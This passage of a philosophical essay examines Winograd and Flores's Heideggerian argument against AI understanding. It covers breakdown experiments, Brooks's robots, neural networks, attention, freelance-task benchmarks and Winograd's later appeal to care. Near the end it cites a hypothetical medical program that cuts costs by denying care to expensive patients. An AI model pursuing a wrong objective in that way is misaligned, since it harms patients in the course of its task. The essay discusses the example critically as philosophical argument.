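The exponent α shows how far the fluctuations in a movement depend on earlier ones. It is 0.5 when they are independent, as in white noise, and higher when they stay correlated over long periods, reaching 1 in pink noise. Some psychologists take such long correlations as a sign of a system whose parts continually alter one another's behavior, rather than a chain of separate modules with fixed jobs. Dotov and colleagues therefore predicted long correlations while the mouse worked, because hand and mouse would then be acting as one system, and a loss of those correlations when the mouse failed.

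The researchers found that α was significantly above 0.5 before and after the malfunction, and the two periods did not differ. During the malfunction it was significantly lower than in either period, though still just above 0.5. They had hoped for a complete change to white noise, and they attributed the remaining correlation to the mouse still being partly usable. Their method may also have hidden part of the drop, because a five-second block that covers a three-second malfunction includes two seconds of normal play.

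The second experiment tested attention. The malfunction now began 30 seconds into a single trial and lasted six seconds, and the students counted down from 400. Of thirteen participants, the researchers excluded two who let the blue dot leave the screen and two who stopped counting and never resumed, which left nine. They used video recordings to count the numbers each person spoke in ten six-second blocks, five before the malfunction, one during it and four after. The students counted significantly more slowly during the malfunction and then returned to about their earlier rate. Including the two who stopped counting would have made the effect larger.

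The samples were small, and both results have simpler explanations. The malfunction made the pointer jump at random, and people correcting random jumps will probably move their hands more randomly. It also made the game harder, so the students may have counted more slowly because they were busy, even if they never thought about the mouse. An equally difficult game with a working mouse would have helped separate these possibilities. The researchers admitted that they had measured attention only indirectly, but considered a shift of attention the most plausible explanation.

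Later work by some of the same researchers strengthens the case. Dotov and Chemero (2014), in *Breaking the perception-action cycle*, reported that participants took a more cognitive attitude to the task when they could no longer make sense of what was happening. Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, used a stronger disturbance, which they expected to make the tool present-at-hand. The players steered worse but remembered more features unrelated to the task. A second experiment replicated both results, and the disturbance did not necessarily cause a stress response. The improvement in memory is the most interesting finding, because a game that was merely more demanding should have left people with less attention for irrelevant features.

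In *Bee-ing In the World*, Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand disputed the interpretation of the 2010 study. They argued that the players never stopped interacting with the mouse. The players used it as a broken mouse, and their odd movements make sense as attempts to fix it or find out what was wrong. Dotov, Nie and Chemero had already said that the mouse stayed in use, so the dispute is over whether it ever stopped being part of a larger system.

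Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues asked ten students in virtual-reality headsets to follow a buzzing "bee" with their gaze. The bee was visible for twelve seconds, then only audible, then audible without any clue to its direction, and then the clues returned in reverse order. The researchers computed a measure closely related to α for the angle between gaze and bee. It averaged 0.33 with sight and sound, 0.52 with sound alone and 0.68 with no information about direction, and then returned to 0.53 and 0.32. These figures can't be compared with those for the mouse, because they describe errors of aim rather than hand movements. But they show that the pattern of fluctuations can change a great deal when no tool has broken, so such a change is weaker evidence that a tool has left the system.

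Together, the experiments give moderate support to the modest claim about breakdown. When a familiar tool misbehaves, people coordinate their movements differently and some of their attention shifts, probably to the tool.

These results do not show that smooth action involves no representations. Dotov and colleagues contrast the absorbed carpenter with a symbolic AI program that stores a hammer as a list of propositions, such as that it weighs 22 ounces and can drive nails. They are surely right that people are rarely aware of such a list while they hammer, but a brain could still use information of which its owner is unaware. Suppose that the students' brains contained a model of how the pointer responds to the hand, and used it to predict the pointer's movement. While the mouse worked, the predictions would succeed and the students would have no reason to think about the mouse. When the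 pointer started to jump, the predictions would fail, the students' hands would make irregular corrections, and they would have less attention to spare for counting. Theories with and without an inner model therefore predict the same results. To decide between them, researchers would need evidence about what guides the hand while the mouse is working, which neither α nor the counting rate provides.

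### Designing for breakdown

Winograd and Flores applied the idea of breakdown mainly to design. Their ideal was a tool that people can use without thinking about it. In a passage quoted in Open Education Alberta's *Writing Equipment*, they wrote that a good word processor lets people operate on words and paragraphs "without being aware of formulating and giving commands". Since no program always achieves this, they asked designers to plan for the places where it will fail. They called these possible failures "the space of all potential breakdowns", a phrase quoted in the University of Warwick notes.

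Suppose the designer of a word processor asks what could stop typed characters from appearing. The document might be locked because a colleague has it open. If the program ignores the keystroke, the writer will start checking the keyboard. A message about a file-access error would be little better, because the writer would have to learn about file systems to finish a letter. A designer who has anticipated the problem can have the program name the colleague and offer to open a copy. The writer is still interrupted, but can deal with the problem in terms of documents and colleagues and then go back to writing. As Capurro describes the approach, a system's flexibility depends on how well it anticipates such situations and so remains a tool.

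Some interruptions are worth keeping. Most users welcome a program that deliberately interrupts them before it erases a year's work. Designers also can't foresee every breakdown, so they have to learn about many of them by watching people work and seeing where they get stuck. This advice is useful whether or not people have mental representations of the keyboard.

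## From Heidegger to computers: the argument against explicit representation

Winograd and Flores's advice to designers works whatever goes on in a typist's head. Their conclusion about computers does not, because it depends on a contrast between how people cope with situations and how programs do. In their preface, Winograd and Flores wrote that they wanted to dissolve questions such as "Can computers think?" more than to solve them, and they never set the argument out as a proof. It can be reconstructed in steps:

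1. People carry out most skilled activity without explicit representations.
2. They form representations when a breakdown interrupts them, and they do so against a background that nobody can state in full.
3. A program works only with the objects, properties and relations that its designer spelled out.
4. Understanding requires the ability to cope with what nobody has spelled out.
5. Therefore, such a program does not understand.

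Steps 1 and 2 come from the book's account of Heidegger in chapter 3, and steps 3 and 4 from its discussion of computers in chapters 7 and 8. The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4 alone, but steps 1 and 2 make step 4 believable, because if people mostly cope without descriptions, even a very long description will leave out much of what they can do. Someone could accept everything Winograd and Flores took from Heidegger and still avoid the conclusion by building a machine to which step 3 does not apply.

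### Blindness

Winograd and Flores called the limitation in step 3 "blindness". Anyone who describes a situation as objects with properties can consider only what those terms express. They did not regard this as a mistake, since nobody can describe anything without choosing some terms. It is a problem for a program because the program has only that description to work with.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to assign patients to beds. Its designers represented each patient by a diagnosis and an expected length of stay, and each bed as occupied or free. The program moves a frightened woman next to a man who shouts all night. The designers can add a field for noisy patients, but the program will still move someone away from the window where her husband waves to her from the parking lot. A nurse filling in the same form may also forget about the husband, but the nurse can look up from the form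 and notice what it leaves out.

Winograd and Flores's claim in step 3 concerns kinds of things, not particular cases. SHRDLU could learn the word "steeple", but only as a name for a stack of blocks. The claim allows that a program can do things its programmer did not foresee. A chess programmer spells out the pieces and the legal moves, and the program then finds moves the programmer would never have thought of.

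Step 4 is more contentious, because understanding comes in degrees. A chess player who fails to notice that her opponent is ill may still understand chess very well. By itself, the step supports the conclusion that a program does not understand situations as people do, but it gives less support to the claim that the program understands nothing.

### Accidental representation

Step 3 also assumes that a machine's representations are the ones its designer put there. Winograd and Flores discussed an exception they called accidental representation, in which an observer notices that a machine's states match something in the world although nobody designed them to.

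Suppose an engineer builds a machine that flashes colored lights in a shop window, and a customer discovers that the red light always comes on at high tide. The customer could use the machine as a tide table, but nothing in it depends on the sea. If the tides shifted, the lights would keep the same schedule.

Now suppose the engineer wants a machine to open a floodgate, makes thousands of small random changes to its circuits, and keeps those that make the gate open at better times. Eventually a signal in some part of the circuit rises and falls with the tide. Nobody wrote a symbol for the tide, so in Winograd and Flores's sense this representation is accidental too. But it isn't a coincidence, because the engineer kept the circuits in which the match was useful. Winograd and Flores knew that someone might develop a machine this way, but they set the exception aside. That was fair in 1986,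 because the programs they were criticizing came from people who had a subject in mind and wrote symbols for it.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, count Winograd and Flores among the forerunners of the broader view that all computation depends on an observer. Bishop and Nasuto argue that physical facts alone do not settle what counts as a machine's states, where the machine ends or what its states stand for. They use this to argue that computation alone cannot produce consciousness, a stronger claim than Winograd and Flores's argument requires. Their view fits the shop window well but the floodgate less well, because the match between circuit and tide helps explain why the gate opens when it does, whether or not anyone is watching.

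### Vera and Simon's reply, and Clancey's

A person's brain may use representations that the person is unaware of. This is a weakness in step 1, and the experiments with a faulty mouse could not remove it. In 1993 Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the symbolic approach against researchers who, like Winograd and Flores, started from people's activity in particular situations.

They used the word "symbol" very broadly. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, quotes them as holding that DNA represents information symbolically, and that one can model a human driver as a program that recognizes patterns and applies rules. They also classed Rodney Brooks's robots as "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", though Brooks said that his machines did without representations. Nobody is aware of their own DNA, so if DNA contains symbols, then symbols can function unnoticed, and the carpenter's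 lack of attention to the hammer is no evidence against symbols in the carpenter's brain.

William Clancey, an AI researcher, replied that Vera and Simon had confused two kinds of representation. One kind is something people perceive and interpret, such as a sentence or a drawing. The other is a structure inside an animal that a scientist finds to correspond to something outside it, and this correspondence means something to the scientist. A biologist reads DNA as a code, for example, but the person who carries it does not interpret it. Similarly, a symbolic model of a driver may predict what the driver will do without being the mechanism that turns the wheel. Clancey did not reject such models, and he accepted that people represent things inwardly, for instance when they talk silently to themselves. But he objected that a term covering vending machines, cats and people was too coarse to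 help anyone understand the brain or design a robot.

Clancey also proposed an alternative mechanism, drawing on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. In his account, groups of neurons organize themselves anew during each activity, and perception and movement shape each other throughout, rather than the brain retrieving stored descriptions and then acting on them.

Clancey was right that a successful description need not be the mechanism, but this does not show that the mechanism contains no representations. If a scientist alters one structure in a rat's brain and the rat then turns at the wrong corner of a familiar maze, the scientist has found more than a convenient way to describe the rat. Step 1 therefore holds up best as the narrower claim that people do much skilled activity without consulting descriptions. This still counts against the idea that carpenters reason from lists of facts about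 hammers. It does not establish a general difference between brains and computers, since computers can also contain structures that nobody consults as descriptions.

### Brooks's robots and Preston's reading

Vera and Simon had argued that Brooks's robots supported the symbolic side, but according to Winograd's 1989 paper on Heidegger and system design, the philosopher Beth Preston thought they supported Heidegger's.

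At MIT, Brooks built mobile robots that he called Creatures. A conventional robot of the time built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. Brooks instead divided the control system into activities that ran in parallel, each with its own connection from sensing to movement. One might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. The programs had no variables to fill in, no rules to select and no symbols with meanings attached. Brooks insisted on testing each stage in the real world because he thought simplified worlds had misled earlier researchers.

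Preston argued that Dreyfus's critique is best read as an objection to one way of studying intelligent behavior and a sketch of another, not as a proof that AI is impossible. She thought researchers at MIT had already put this alternative into practice successfully. On her reading, steps 1 and 2 become advice to engineers not to make a machine describe the world before it can act.

Brooks denied any debt to Heidegger. Under a heading that distinguished his work from German philosophy, he wrote that it rested purely on engineering considerations. Winograd still counted him as influenced, because Dreyfus had kept Heidegger's ideas in the debate for twenty years. This is weak evidence, but Brooks's independence is more useful to the argument than a debt would be, since an engineer with no interest in Heidegger reached a similar view of representation by trying to make robots work.

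Winograd's reservation was that Brooks and his colleagues still explained behavior by mechanisms, though of a different kind, which brought them closer to Maturana than to Heidegger. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect the robots to fail. Blindness is a bigger problem for the robots, because Brooks and his colleagues replaced a list of objects with a list of activities and still chose what was on it. A robot with an activity for avoiding obstacles and none for greeting people will steer around a visitor exactly as it steers around a chair.

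### Machines that learn their own categories

To escape step 3 altogether, a machine would have to develop its own way of dividing up the world. In chapter 8, Winograd and Flores considered several kinds of learning program. Some adjust numbers within a scheme the programmer has fixed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, learned how much weight to give to features of the board that he had chosen. Others form new concepts by combining the ones they start with. Winograd and Flores thought neither kind gets beyond its designer's terms. They also discussed systems that begin with little structure and develop their own through interaction with their surroundings. The blindness described in step 3 need not limit such a system, but they expected little from this approach in practice.

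That expectation has not held up. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn in roughly this way. An algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, a little at a time, to reduce the network's errors on its training data. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, notes that nobody can point to the line of code that tells a network what a face is. No human specifies the categories, which emerge from the data and the network's architecture, so step 3, as it stands, is false of these systems. Morozov (2024), in *The AI We Deserve*, likewise writes that generative AI works on principles "far removed from those attacked by philosophically inclined skeptics".

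A network's internal states are closer to the floodgate circuit. Part of the network responds to faces because doing so reduced its errors during training, not because a programmer decided to represent faces. Winograd and Flores treated such cases as exceptions, but they are now the norm.

Step 3 might be repaired by appealing to what people still choose when they build a network. Shakeri argues that engineers choose the architecture, and that this choice restricts what can show up for the network at all, while training only finds values for the weights. One could add that people also choose the training data and the measure of error. The repaired premise would then be that a network works only with what its architecture, data and training allow it to pick up. This is true, but people also work only with what their senses, brains and upbringing allow them to pick up. The repair therefore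 replaces the original premise's sharp difference between programs and people with a difference of degree, and nobody has shown that it must be large.

### Attention and the two ways of meeting a hammer

Shakeri grants that neural networks do much that Dreyfus doubted machines could do, and that they can even pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules about context. But he argues that they never get beyond the present-at-hand. His main example is attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word in a text to the others.

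The model first turns each token, meaning a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. From this list it computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying the query of the one with the key of the other. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to average the values:

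Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d*ₖ is the length of each key. In "The carpenter hit the nail because it was sticking out", a model might put a large weight on "nail" when processing "it". For Shakeri, this makes every token an object with measurable properties. The model calculates over words, whereas a speaker absorbed in a conversation simply uses them.

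Zhang (2024), in *Should We Fear Large Language Models?*, had come close to the opposite conclusion. People use hammers to drive nails more often than to pry boards apart. But if someone is taking furniture to pieces, prying becomes much more likely:

*P*(pry | taking furniture apart) > *P*(pry)

Zhang describes readiness-to-hand as a web of links between things, actions and purposes, each with a probability that depends on the context. A language model also computes probabilities that depend on context, since it predicts the next word from the words so far. Zhang infers that language models approximate both ready-to-hand and present-at-hand relations. On Zhang's account, they lack the knowledge that people express by acting, and they don't observe things directly.

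Shakeri's argument moves too quickly from how the mechanism works to what it can deal with. A physiologist can describe a carpenter's neurons as objects with measurable firing rates, but this does not show that the carpenter treats the hammer as present-at-hand. Clancey found the same confusion in Vera and Simon, though here a critic of AI is making it. Shakeri says he is offering an interpretation and not claiming that machine operations are identical to Heidegger's structures. But in that case the comparison cannot establish a limit on what attention can do.

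Zhang's argument leaves out the physical use of things. Heidegger held that people discover readiness-to-hand only through such use, and someone who had read every book on carpentry could get all the probabilities right and still be unable to drive a nail. But Zhang does identify what the earlier programs were missing. Schank's scripts and Minsky's frames required a program to choose the right context from a list. A language model needs no such list to treat "pen" as a writing instrument in a spy story, because the surrounding words change the probabilities.

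### Doing the work and understanding it

No client's instructions mention everything that matters, so if computers could not cope with what is left unstated, they should fail at ordinary commissioned work. The Remote Labor Index is a rough test of this. It measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort.

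A freelance project is tidier than a contentious meeting, and it ends in a product that someone can inspect. The model still failed at most projects, but the success rate has risen so fast in little more than a year that a fixed limit looks less and less like the cause. These agents run on learned networks, so their success does not refute an argument about hand-written programs. But nobody can now extend that argument to computers in general by predicting that they will fail at such work.

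Errors are similarly weak evidence for a lack of understanding. Shakeri cites image generators that draw pants with three legs, and attributes this to their having no world in which pants are something to wear. He also reports a technical explanation by Kamb and Ganguli, who found that certain image models assemble pictures from small patches that fit their neighbors but need not form a sensible whole. If a better model always drew two legs, Shakeri would presumably not conclude that it had acquired a world, so it is hard to see why a third leg should be strong evidence that a model lacks one.

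Someone can still insist that understanding is more than performance. In that case, they need to say what else it requires.

### Winograd's recent answer: care

Winograd's answer in *Machines of Caring Grace*, his contribution to the forum on Morozov's essay, is care. He quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", and considered it just as true of large language models as of symbolic AI. He wrote that care is a foundation of human meaning, not a kind of intelligence. He compared AI to a bureaucracy whose clerk understands your concern but says the rules leave no choice.

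In 2025 Winograd revisited the book's argument in light of the success of language models, in a talk at Berkeley reported by the design newsletter Sendfull. In October he gave a talk at the Topos Institute, a research organization. His slides, *What’s up with AI* (Winograd, 2025), list ten possible differences between humans and computers, among them consciousness, understanding and thinking, and then add care. The institute had earlier published *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), an essay that takes up the book's warning about hidden assumptions in technological research.

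The same slides apply the argument about background to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Winograd objected that alignment naively assumes there are general human values that someone can articulate. This objection is reasonable against any method that starts from a written list of values, but weaker against methods that learn from examples of people's judgments, for the same reason that step 3 is weaker against neural networks. Winograd seems to have moved somewhat away from blindness as an explanation. In *Machines of Caring Grace* he wrote that technology favors a single globalized world view because of how people collect data, train networks and deploy models, not because of "closed world" assumptions.

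Winograd told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that AI is "tremendously useful in an operational sense", but that people should not use it where human care matters most. He added that what machines take over depends on what people let them take over. At Berkeley he borrowed Flores's comparison of the situation to whitewater rafting, in which the crew cannot control the river but can learn to steer.

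Winograd's argument about care differs from the book's argument about blindness, which concerned what a program could pick up and has largely been overtaken by learning. The newer argument is about whether anything matters to the system, and a higher score on freelance projects does not settle that. It is not a complete break from the book, since Winograd and Flores had already tied language to commitment, and a speaker can hardly be committed to anything if nothing matters to it.

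Shakeri tries to derive a prediction from the same idea. He argues that an AI system does not face death, so nothing is at stake for it and it cannot recognize when its objective is the wrong one. One of his examples is a medical program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. But a language model asked to review this policy can readily write that the policy is wrong and explain why. Shakeri could answer that the model still has nothing at stake, but then a system with nothing at stake has produced the objection, so a lack of care does not prevent a system from objecting. Winograd's use of the idea is easier to defend because he offers it mainly as advice about which work people should keep for themselves.
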